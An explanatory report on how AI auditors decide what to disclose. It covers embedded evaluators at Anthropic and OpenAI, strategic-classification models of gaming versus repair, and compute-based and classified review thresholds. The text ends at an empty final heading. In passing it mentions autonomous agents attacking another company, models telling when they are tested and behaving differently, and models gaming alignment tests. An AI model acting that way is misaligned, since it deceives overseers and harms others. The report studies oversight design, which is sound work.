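# How Much AI Auditors Should Reveal About What Triggers Their Scrutiny

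## Who audits AI models and what an auditor can disclose

An AI audit is a formal examination of an AI model, and often of the company that built it, to find out what harm the model could do and whether the company has that harm under control. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "audit" for the whole formalized process and "evaluation" for the procedures within it. Evaluations include benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks), red-teaming exercises (people trying to make the model misbehave) and uplift studies (measurements of how much the model helps someone do a task). Most of the audits discussed here are of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

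An auditor has to decide how much to disclose about an audit. A developer that knows what the auditor looks for can fix those problems, and outsiders who know can check whether the auditor is doing a decent job. But the same knowledge lets a developer tune a model to pass without making it less dangerous. Tax agencies, bank supervisors and environmental inspectors have faced this problem for decades. AI auditors are newer to it, and until late 2026 some of the best-known ones needed the developer's permission to publish anything.

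### Outside auditors, government testers and embedded evaluators

An outside auditor works from its own offices, with whatever access to the model and its documents the developer grants. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work for such groups: running their own tests on early versions of a model, reviewing the company's test methods, and having subject experts try the model on real tasks from their field. It also includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, which required testers to submit any publication for written approval and to keep certain information confidential, including the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract.

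Governments also test AI models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads evaluations of early versions of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Newsday reported that a June 2026 executive order added a voluntary framework for vetting the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. The government kept the framework confidential, including a classified threshold for which models count as frontier models. In September, advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to release the framework.

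An embedded evaluator works inside the company, on its systems and among its staff. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues for this approach in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says that testing only the final version, shortly before release, comes too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company during development. Its example is the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous agents, which happened well before there was a final version to test. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may be able to tell it is being tested.

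### The arrangements in force in December 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the chief executives of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies' pledges included working with independent external auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The task force that oversees the accord discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

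The accord originally had no deadlines. The task force set them on 3 December, when it met six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, each will form an internal safety team and announce how it plans to introduce internal controls, including checks that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

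Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments covers what an auditor may publish. For now, each company decides that with the auditor it hires, and the two companies with embedded evaluators have agreed to different terms.

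On 15 October, Anthropic became the first company to announce employee-like access for an outside team, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to the publication terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators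 place in the largest banks, though METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and has no regulator's backing.

This is a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. (It did neither.)

Redaction can still remove a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR described the company's right to redact in this case as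 covering any non-public information, which is much wider than the categories announced three weeks earlier. METR used its own right to disclose all this, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and that most of the best evidence is missing, but they cannot check how METR reached them.

The redaction rights have not stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that one of the company's models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research, but judged that the company's evidence did not establish this, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that risks had been low in July but found it plausible that Anthropic's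 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes their assignments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will search for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for its results. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings as it goes.

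According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The publication terms, which Mowshowitz also quotes, let OpenAI request redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

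The fullest account of any of these deals is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks from early December examining the tests that OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and similar behavior in its models, and Transluce will not be paid. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will tell the public what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

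In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the pilots fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The critics seem to be right about access, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

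### What there is to disclose, and to whom

All of these terms protect the company's secrets, but auditors also have secrets, which raise a different problem. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, distinguishes the two in a LessWrong post that classifies existing assessments. He says METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk relies on company information that readers cannot see, while the dangerous-capability tests run by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute rely on information that the assessors withhold. In his classification, auditors have secrets of their own only when they produce new facts by testing, not when they just review evidence the company supplied.

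An imaginary auditor responsible for 20 models shows what those secrets might be. It has seven things that it could publish or keep back:

| Item | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fact about a model or developer that brings it under review | Training compute above a set amount |
| Selection rule | The procedure for picking which of the models in scope to examine, and when | Five of the 20 each quarter, by lot |
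| Draw | The outcome of a random selection | The names of this quarter's five |
| Test topics | The capabilities or behaviors under test | Help with breaking into computer networks |
| Test items | The actual questions or tasks | 200 particular requests |
| Pass mark | The score that separates a pass from a fail | Complying with at most 10 of the 200 |
| Results | What the audit found | This model complied with 40 |

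An auditor can disclose some parts of its plan and withhold others. It might announce that it picks five models a quarter at random but withhold their names until the testers arrive, or publish the topics but use held-out test items, which developers have not seen and cannot train on. In OpenAI's pilots, there is less to withhold because the company and the assessors agreed on the subjects in advance, and the four questions Apollo will investigate are on Apollo's website. Transluce will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, which probably makes it hard to keep test items from the company even if Transluce wanted to.

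An auditor can disclose any of the seven to some recipients and not to others. The recipients that matter are the public, the developer under audit, rival developers, and an overseer, such as a regulator or board committee, that checks the auditor's work. Anything made public reaches all of them, including rivals, and that was Anthropic's reason for its November redactions.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues for publishing evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She says companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because sharing detail privately with a competitor is so difficult socially and legally. Publishing also lets scientists outside the companies take part and makes it easier to tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. She does not want everything published, and METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident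 included a methodology appendix but left out the prompts and code. Anthropic, on the other side, argues that some of what evaluators see would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the public should get the evaluators' reasoned conclusions and some of the evidence.

The obvious compromise is tiered disclosure, which gives the public, the developer and an overseer different information. Transluce's pilot uses a version of this, giving the public a redacted report and the committee a complete one. Its weakness is that the committee, though independent of OpenAI's management, is part of the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

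Staufer and colleagues propose that auditors report their work in an audit card, a structured summary of who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how, with what access and resources, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each component 0 for no information, 1 for minimal reporting and 2 for comprehensive reporting. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on stating limitations (1.30), what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how (1.15), and very low on access and resources (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). These scores measure only how thoroughly a report describes the work, so a thorough account of a poor evaluation could score well.

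The card covers only part of what an auditor's disclosure policy needs. It has a place for topics, methods and results, and for whether the auditor will repeat the evaluation and under what conditions, but not for the rule the auditor used to choose this model over another. Staufer and colleagues note that redaction can protect sensitive parts of a card, but they don't say who should receive one.

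### Gaming and repair

Gaming means changing a model or its paperwork to do better in the audit without reducing the risk the audit is meant to measure. The developer of the model in the table would be gaming if it added a filter that blocked test requests about network break-ins in their usual wording but let the same requests through when reworded. Repair means a change that reduces the risk, whether or not the audit would have detected it. Retraining the model to refuse to help with break-ins, however the request is worded, would be repair.

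Real changes can be a bit of both, since even a crude filter stops some clumsy attackers, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Staufer and colleagues think companies under evaluation have strong incentives to game audits. Cotra notes that when companies report good scores on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), it is hard to know whether the models just learned to game those tests during training.

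Now suppose the auditor publishes the rule that a model fails if it complies with more than 10 of 200 requests for help with breaking into computer networks. One developer realizes that it has neglected the problem and retrains its model. Another builds the filter. Both models might go from complying with 40 of the requests to complying with 6, and both would pass. If the auditor had kept the rule secret, the first developer might never have looked at network break-ins. The second would have had to guess what the audit tested, and if it could not guess well, making the model safer across the board might have been its easiest way to pass. The effect of publishing the rule therefore depends on which response is easier for the developer and how likely the auditor is to catch the filter.

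## Predicting how a developer will respond to published criteria

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification: applicants change themselves in response to a published rule that decides who passes. Most of the research concerns loans, exams and hiring, but an AI auditor can use it to predict, before publishing a criterion, whether a developer is more likely to fix the underlying problem or game the criterion. The auditor needs rough estimates of how much each option would cost the developer, how often the auditor would catch gaming, and how much a pass is worth to the developer.

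### The published rule and the response

The number of books in a family's home predicts how well the children do at school, so a school might be tempted to use it in admissions. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with cheap books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turn this kind of story into a game. In audit terms, it goes like this:

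1. The auditor, who knows what it costs to change each feature of a model, publishes a rule that passes some models and fails others.
2. The developer reads the rule and may change its model's features, at a cost.
3. The auditor applies the rule to the changed features. It has done well if its verdict fits the model as it was before the changes.

A pass is worth 1 to the developer and a fail is worth −1, so turning a fail into a pass gains it 2. It will make the change that earns a pass at the smallest loss to itself if that loss is less than 2, and otherwise it will do nothing.

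An auditor that can predict this response can raise the pass mark to allow for it. Suppose models get a safety score from 0 to 10, a true score of 6 is safe enough, and tuning can add up to 2 points before it takes more effort than a pass is worth. If the auditor publishes a pass mark of 8, the models that pass will be roughly those with a true score of at least 6. But developers of safe models with true scores between 6 and 8 will then have to tune them as well. Hardt and colleagues prove that the auditor can find a nearly optimal rule efficiently under some natural assumptions about how much effort gaming takes, though not under all. Their method beat a standard classifier on review spam data from a Brazilian social network, even when there was only a little gaming.

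This game doesn't account for a developer repairing the model, because the auditor's verdict has to fit the original version. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan allow for real improvement in their 2020 paper *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* Their agents divide effort between work that makes them better and work that only makes them look better. A published rule can encourage the real work only if no mix of gaming reaches the same scores with less total effort. A weighted sum of the scores is enough when that condition holds, but no rule that rewards higher scores will work when it fails.

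For example, suppose an auditor publishes two scores, one for refusing break-in requests in their usual wording and one for refusing a fixed set of reworded requests. A week of retraining adds 10 points to both scores. A week spent on a keyword filter adds 15 points to the first score only, and a week spent teaching the model to recognize the auditor's particular rewordings adds 15 points to the second only. Matching a week of retraining would take two-thirds of a week on each trick, or 1.33 weeks in total, so the developer gains more from retraining if the auditor weights the scores equally. If the auditor counts only the usual wording, the developer gains more from the filter. If each trick added 30 points a week, the two tricks together would match a week of retraining in only two-thirds of a week, and the auditor would need a different test because no weighting of these two scores would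 make retraining the better choice.

### The chance of catching a developer that tunes

Checking for gaming can make it more expensive than repair. Suppose repairing a model costs a developer $5 million, tuning it to the published check costs $1 million, and a pass is worth more than $5 million. If the auditor only publishes the check, the developer tunes. But if the auditor also looks for tuning, has a 30% chance of finding it, and can make the developer lose $20 million when it does, the expected cost of tuning rises to $7 million ($1 million plus 30% of $20 million), and the developer repairs the model instead.

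| Chance of finding the tuning | Developer's loss if the auditor finds it | Expected cost of tuning | Developer's choice, if repair costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 1 | Tune |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | Repair |
| 30% | 5 | 2.5 | Tune |
| 90% | 5 | 5.5 | Repair |

The lower rows are probably closer to the situation of AI auditors in the United States today. The White House pledges are voluntary, so a developer that games an audit mostly risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers. If that loss is 5 rather than 20, the auditor has to detect the tuning more than 80% of the time.

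*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the general version of this calculation. The developer stops gaming when the chance of detection, multiplied by what it loses on detection, is at least as large as what it saves by gaming. The loss includes the value of the pass and any penalty. The saving is the cost of repair minus the cost of gaming or, if repair costs more than a pass is worth, the value of the pass minus the cost of gaming. For example, if a pass is worth only 3 to the developer in the table, a strong enough check will stop it from tuning, but it still won't repair the model. It will fail the audit or stay away from it, which a voluntary scheme may allow.

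The running example is a loan applicant who can earn more income or fake it, earn a credential but not fake it, or misreport assets. Earning the credential costs 0.6, faking income costs 0.3 and faking assets costs 0.2, and any of these would be enough to get the loan. An applicant caught faking loses 2. If the lender catches 5% of fakes, faking assets has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant does that. If it catches 40%, the expected cost is 1.0 for faking assets and 1.1 for faking income, so the same applicant earns the credential. The published rule is the same in both cases, so whether a criterion is gameable depends partly on how well the auditor checks it.

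Uneven checking can shift cheating to whatever is checked less. With the same numbers, if the lender raises its detection rate to 40% for assets but leaves it at 5% for income, the applicant fakes income instead, at a total cost of 0.4. Likewise, if an AI auditor gets very good at spotting filters, developers may switch to something else, such as training on material that resembles the test.

Developers respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a 10% chance of losing 60 deters them as much as a 30% chance of losing 20. But audits sometimes accuse the innocent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties with little detection, whereas a planner who cares about everyone prefers lighter penalties with more detection. They also find that it is best to check just enough to deter gaming.

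All of this assumes that the auditor knows how much effort tuning and repair would take, but it usually won't. The effort of tuning seems easier to estimate. Before publishing a criterion, the auditor can ask a few of its own engineers to get an unsafe model past it, and if they manage it in an afternoon, a developer will too. Repair is harder to estimate because the developer knows far more about it than the auditor does and has some reason to exaggerate the effort.

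### What happens when the auditor hides the rule

An auditor could instead keep the criterion secret. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions, but they accept that some rules may work only in secret.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) make the stronger argument that hiding a rule can make its decisions less accurate. People who can't see the rule still try to game it by guessing what it is. Germans, for example, once pooled their data to reverse-engineer the country's secret credit score. Because people act on their guesses rather than the actual rule, the firm using it no longer knows how they will respond.

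A small error in guessing the pass mark can have large effects, because people who make changes in order to pass usually aim to score only just enough. If applicants believe the pass mark is 79 when it is really 80, everyone who works their way up to 79 fails. The guess looked accurate because few applicants originally scored between 79 and 80, but now a large group does.

Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error under secrecy the "price of opacity". They show that it must be positive if hiding the rule changes the verdict in more than twice as many cases as the open rule gets wrong. Suppose the open rule gets 5% of cases wrong, and hiding it changes the verdict in 12% of cases. Those changes can correct at most the original 5%, so at least 7% of cases are new mistakes, and the error rate rises from 5% to at least 7%.

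They tested this on 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper, with simulated applicants who guessed the rule from a sample of other people's results. When each applicant saw only a few results, keeping the rule secret lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The reduction was still about 4 points when each applicant saw 4,096 results. Applicants with few contacts did worst. One applicant would have received the loan on her true details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she guessed the rule badly, changed her details and was refused.

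The result is limited because the lender in the experiment hid a rule designed for applicants who could see it. A lender that could predict how applicants would guess could design a better secret rule. Ghalme and colleagues also show cases where the price of opacity is negative.

In Ghalme and colleagues' model, every verdict that secrecy changes goes from a pass to a fail. Some qualified applicants lose out, but nobody passes who would have failed under the open rule. That is bad for a bank that counts wrongful fails and wrongful passes equally. An auditor testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would probably accept quite a few wrongful fails to avoid one wrongful pass, so for that auditor this result is more of an argument for secrecy. The argument for openness is stronger where a wrongful fail does a lot of harm, or where a developer that knew the criterion would have repaired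 its model, a possibility Ghalme and colleagues leave out.

### Publishing part of the rule

An auditor can also disclose its criteria partially. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a decision-maker that announces a set of possible rules that includes the real one. An employer does this when it tells candidates which topics an interview will cover but not the questions. An auditor does the same when it publishes its test topics but withholds the test items.

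A small example shows that a partial announcement can work better than a full one. Applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only those with at least 1.9 are qualified. Applicants gain 1 by passing and lose 1 for each point they raise their score. The best fully public rule sets the pass mark at 2. Everyone who starts above 1 then gains by raising their score to 2, including the unqualified applicants between 1 and 1.9, so the rule gets only 55% of cases right.

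Now suppose the decision-maker says only that the pass mark is either 1.8 or 2, and applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. Going from 1.8 to 2 raises an applicant's chance of passing by only 0.1, so it is worth doing only for applicants above 1.9, who are less than 0.1 away from 2. Unqualified applicants stop at 1.8 or stay where they are and fail, while qualified applicants go to 2 and pass, so the rule is now right about every applicant.

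The trick works because the applicants give a 90% chance to a pass mark that isn't the real one, and the announcement, though true, leaves them with that belief. An auditor could play this trick about once, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, they come back with every new model, and they would know the real mark after the first round of results.

Cohen and colleagues also find, more generally, that full disclosure always produces the fewest wrongful fails. They find that disclosing nothing never produces more wrongful passes than full disclosure, though a partial announcement may produce fewer than either. This agrees with the earlier point about secrecy, that an auditor should disclose less as wrongful passes become more serious relative to wrongful fails.

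The results also suggest a problem with vague criteria. If applicants think the pass mark could be anywhere in a wide enough range, with every value equally likely, no step upward improves their chance of passing enough to be worth taking, so nobody moves. In the model this counts as a success against gaming, but it should worry an auditor that wants developers to fix problems, because a developer deciding whether to make its AI safer would face the same calculation. A criterion such as "the model must not pose unreasonable cyber risk" might be too vague to game or to act on.

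### Repair in the wrong place

A developer that fixes real problems may still leave people worse protected if it fixes only those the auditor measures well. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this case. The auditor looks at statistics about several kinds of harm, such as a system's error rates for different groups of people. Differential privacy protects the people in the data by adding random noise to each statistic, and a fixed privacy budget limits the total accuracy that can be divided among the statistics. The auditor announces how accurate each statistic will be and how much follow-up work each will get. The developer then divides its own safety work to reduce, with the least effort, what the audit will expose.

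The developer puts more work into the harms that the auditor sees clearly, so more harm remains where the auditor sees poorly. Burnat and Davidson measure the damage as a weighted sum of the remaining harms, where each harm's weight is how poorly the auditor sees it multiplied by how much it matters to society. They prove that this response makes the total strictly higher than an even split of the safety work would when there are two equally large harms with equal repair costs, the developer spends its whole budget, and the harm the auditor sees less well has at least as much weight as the other. Safety work has diminishing returns, so moving it from the poorly seen harm to the clearly seen one adds more harm than it removes.

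Outside that case, publishing criteria can help or hurt, and an auditor can use this to its advantage. In one worked example, one of three harms matters three times as much as each of the others. If the auditor spreads its attention evenly, the developer spreads its effort evenly too, and 84% of each harm remains. If the auditor announces that 60% of its follow-up work and 80% of the privacy budget will go to the most important harm, the developer shifts real repair to that harm, leaving 69% of it and 95% of each of the other two. Compared with even attention, total harm weighted by importance falls by about 5%, and the measure of poorly observed harm falls by about 17%.

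Focusing scrutiny where initial harm is greatest is not always best, because it ignores how the developer will respond. In simulations where some harms mattered more than others, an algorithm that anticipated this response beat spreading scrutiny evenly by 20–44% at all but the tightest privacy budget, and beat allocating it by importance alone by 13–20%. The simulated developers responded perfectly, however, and Burnat and Davidson say that nobody has yet tested whether real developers respond to announced audit plans in this way.

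Their model concerns noisy statistics, but the problem seems likely to arise whenever an auditor publishes its coverage in detail. If a developer knows that an audit will spend nine days on cyberattacks and one on manipulation, it can assign its safety staff accordingly. An auditor that is happy for the developer to divide its effort that way should publish the split. If the split only reflects which tests exist, it is probably safer to publish the topics without the number of days.

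### When the fear of gaming justifies secrecy

Legal scholars who study secret decision rules have proposed a test for this. Publishing a piece of information creates a serious risk of gaming only if four things are true:

- The criterion is an imperfect stand-in for what the auditor cares about, so there is a gap to exploit.
- The information concerns something the developer can change.
- Changing it is cheap enough to be worthwhile.
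- The change improves the verdict without improving the model.

If any of the four is false, the fear of gaming doesn't justify secrecy. At least one is usually false for the results of a past audit, so those can be published. An auditor can also reveal that it picks models at random, because a developer can't influence the selection. All four are clearly true for exact test items. Test topics are in between, and whether to publish them depends on the downsides in the earlier table.

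The test also depends on how accurate the criterion is. A very accurate criterion is usually hard to game, because the easiest way to do well on it is to make the model safe. An exception would be a quirk of phrasing that unsafe models happened to share, which would identify them well only until developers heard about it. Gaming can do little further damage to a very inaccurate criterion, and publishing it might shame the auditor into finding a better one. The case for secrecy is strongest when the criterion is useful but only moderately accurate, and the auditor lacks the resources to develop a better one.

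The scholars worry most that the people who make the decisions also benefit from hiding them. Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but it also spares a lazy or biased tester embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose it is serving. So the scholars want decision-makers to publish their error rates first, which would give almost no help to someone trying to game the rule, and then to justify any further secrecy in light of those rates. An auditor that refuses disclosure because gaming would let more unsafe models through isn't very convincing if its tests already let many through and it has done little about it.

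This seems right for lenders and employers, who can eventually see which borrowers repaid and which hires worked out. It is harder to apply to AI audits, because there are few frontier models and auditors may discover a wrongful pass only after an accident, if at all. The scholars would treat a missing error rate as a warning sign, which seems too harsh here. An AI auditor could still publish a partial substitute by testing models it has deliberately made unsafe and reporting how many it caught.

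AI auditors have their own reasons to prefer secrecy. The developer often chooses the auditor and controls its access. The published evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored contained almost no information about these arrangements. An auditor that wants the next contract might prefer that nobody could see how easy its tests were.

### When the model reads the criteria

In all these models, the thing under examination changes because someone decides to change it, but a language model can change without anyone deciding. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, so whatever an auditor publishes, including test items, pass marks and example answers, is likely to end up in the training data of later models unless the developer filters it out. The same is true of news stories and forum posts that quote this material.

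This upsets the cost calculation. Tuning cost 1 in the worked example because engineers had to do it. If the test is already in the training data, tuning costs the developer nothing, and it may not know that it has happened. A penalty can't deter a developer from something it isn't aware of doing, although it can give the developer a reason to search its data for audit material and remove it. (Telling such accidents apart from deliberate tuning is a separate problem, which calls for statistical tests.)

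The model may also learn what an audit looks like. Apollo has warned that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. That risk is greater if the model has read detailed descriptions of the test setup, because it could then behave well in that setup and differently elsewhere. This could happen without the developer building a filter, and an engineer reading the training code would find nothing wrong.

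The risk depends on what the auditor publishes. A list of 200 test requests with the desired answers is close to ideal material for training a model to pass the audit without making it safer. A general explanation of why a model shouldn't help people break into computer networks gives it much less to memorize, and training on that explanation might even make the model safer, though that is speculative.

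Public disclosure is harder for an AI auditor to reverse than for a lender. A lender that regrets publishing its rule can write a new one, and applicants have to start again. An auditor can also replace its test items, but it can't easily remove the old ones from the web, and later models may still learn the style and subjects of its tests from them. The auditor can avoid most of this problem by instead giving the material to the developer's safety staff or to an overseer, under an agreement to keep it out of training data, as long as the recipients keep to the agreement.

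## Whether to publish the threshold that triggers a review

An auditor's other criteria matter to a developer only if its model is due for review. The European Union and California use a published threshold based on the amount of computing used to train the model. The US federal government uses a classified test of the model's skill at cyber operations. A published threshold lets developers plan ahead, but it also lets them stop just short of it. A secret threshold is harder to aim below, but a developer may cross it without realizing.

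### The published numbers in Europe and California

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. For language models, engineers estimate it at about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations, and training one with 400 billion parameters on 42 trillion tokens takes about 10^26. The measure appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

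The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and regulators presume a model has it if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk despite the compute. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

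California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model. If it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law doesn't specify how good that framework has to be.

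Crossing either threshold doesn't bring in an outside auditor, because both laws leave most of the testing to the developer. An auditor could use the same kind of threshold to choose which models to review, but it would face the same problems. One is that a fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the European threshold by the end of 2028. An auditor with a fixed staff would have to raise the threshold or spend less time on each model.

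### How the classified threshold works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process that goes roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, working with other officials, build a classified benchmarking process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
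2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is developing qualifies.
3. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director. The agencies share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
4. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality and intellectual-property protections apply.
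5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end with the release to trusted partners, and the public may wait longer. The order also bars treating any of this as a mandatory license, so a developer that never asks about its model breaks no rule.

The order describes the benchmarking process as "classified", but it isn't obvious that the word also covers the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified too and that officials will share it only "as appropriate", though the order applies that phrase to assessments. A developer might therefore learn that its model is covered without learning what the threshold is.

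It is also unclear how much the NSA Director decides. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as letting the Director both set the standard and judge which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. The voluntary framework that was supposed to supply the detail was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). Campaigners are trying to get it released, including by suing.

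### Reasons for keeping the threshold secret

Officials have offered very little justification. The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark. The White House did not reply when Semafor asked why it was keeping the wider, unclassified framework private. An official did tell Axios that the administration wasn't going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified, but that remark explains little and concerns the framework, not the benchmark.

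The substantive reasons for withholding details come from commentators. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests that detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could show malicious actors how to evaluate or improve their own systems. A Tech Policy Press commentary criticizes the lack of a published process but accepts that some technical detail should be classified.

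The concern about helping attackers is a good reason to hide the test items, but a much weaker reason to hide the threshold. A list of the hacking tasks that most worry the NSA would help anyone train a model to attack networks. But if the NSA announced that it covers any model that completes 60% of its tasks, an attacker who hadn't seen the tasks would learn almost nothing.

The risk of gaming is probably a better reason to keep the threshold secret. A developer that knows the threshold and can roughly predict its model's score could train the model to do slightly worse on this kind of task, or submit an early version and finish training later. Both are easy, and neither makes the finished model safer. But predicting the score is hard without seeing the tasks, so here too, hiding the tasks provides most of the protection.

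Companies that submit models often can also work out a secret threshold. Suppose a developer has its own hacking test and submits three models in a year. The government covers the one that scores 60 on the developer's test but not the ones that score 40 and 50. The developer now knows that the threshold falls between 50 and 60 on its own scale, and after submitting a few more models it could aim just below it. A startup with its first powerful model would not have this information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had an advantage because they gave feedback on a draft of the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview.

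The biggest drawback of a secret threshold is that some developers won't come forward. The newsletter *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that, with a classified benchmark, a developer has to engage with the government to find out whether its model is covered. Semafor reported industry concern that companies without a briefing might not opt in because they know too little about the process. A secret threshold makes more sense for an auditor that can examine every model on its own initiative than for one that relies on developers to volunteer, since those developers need the threshold to know whether they should come forward.

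### How Spanish firms responded to a known threshold

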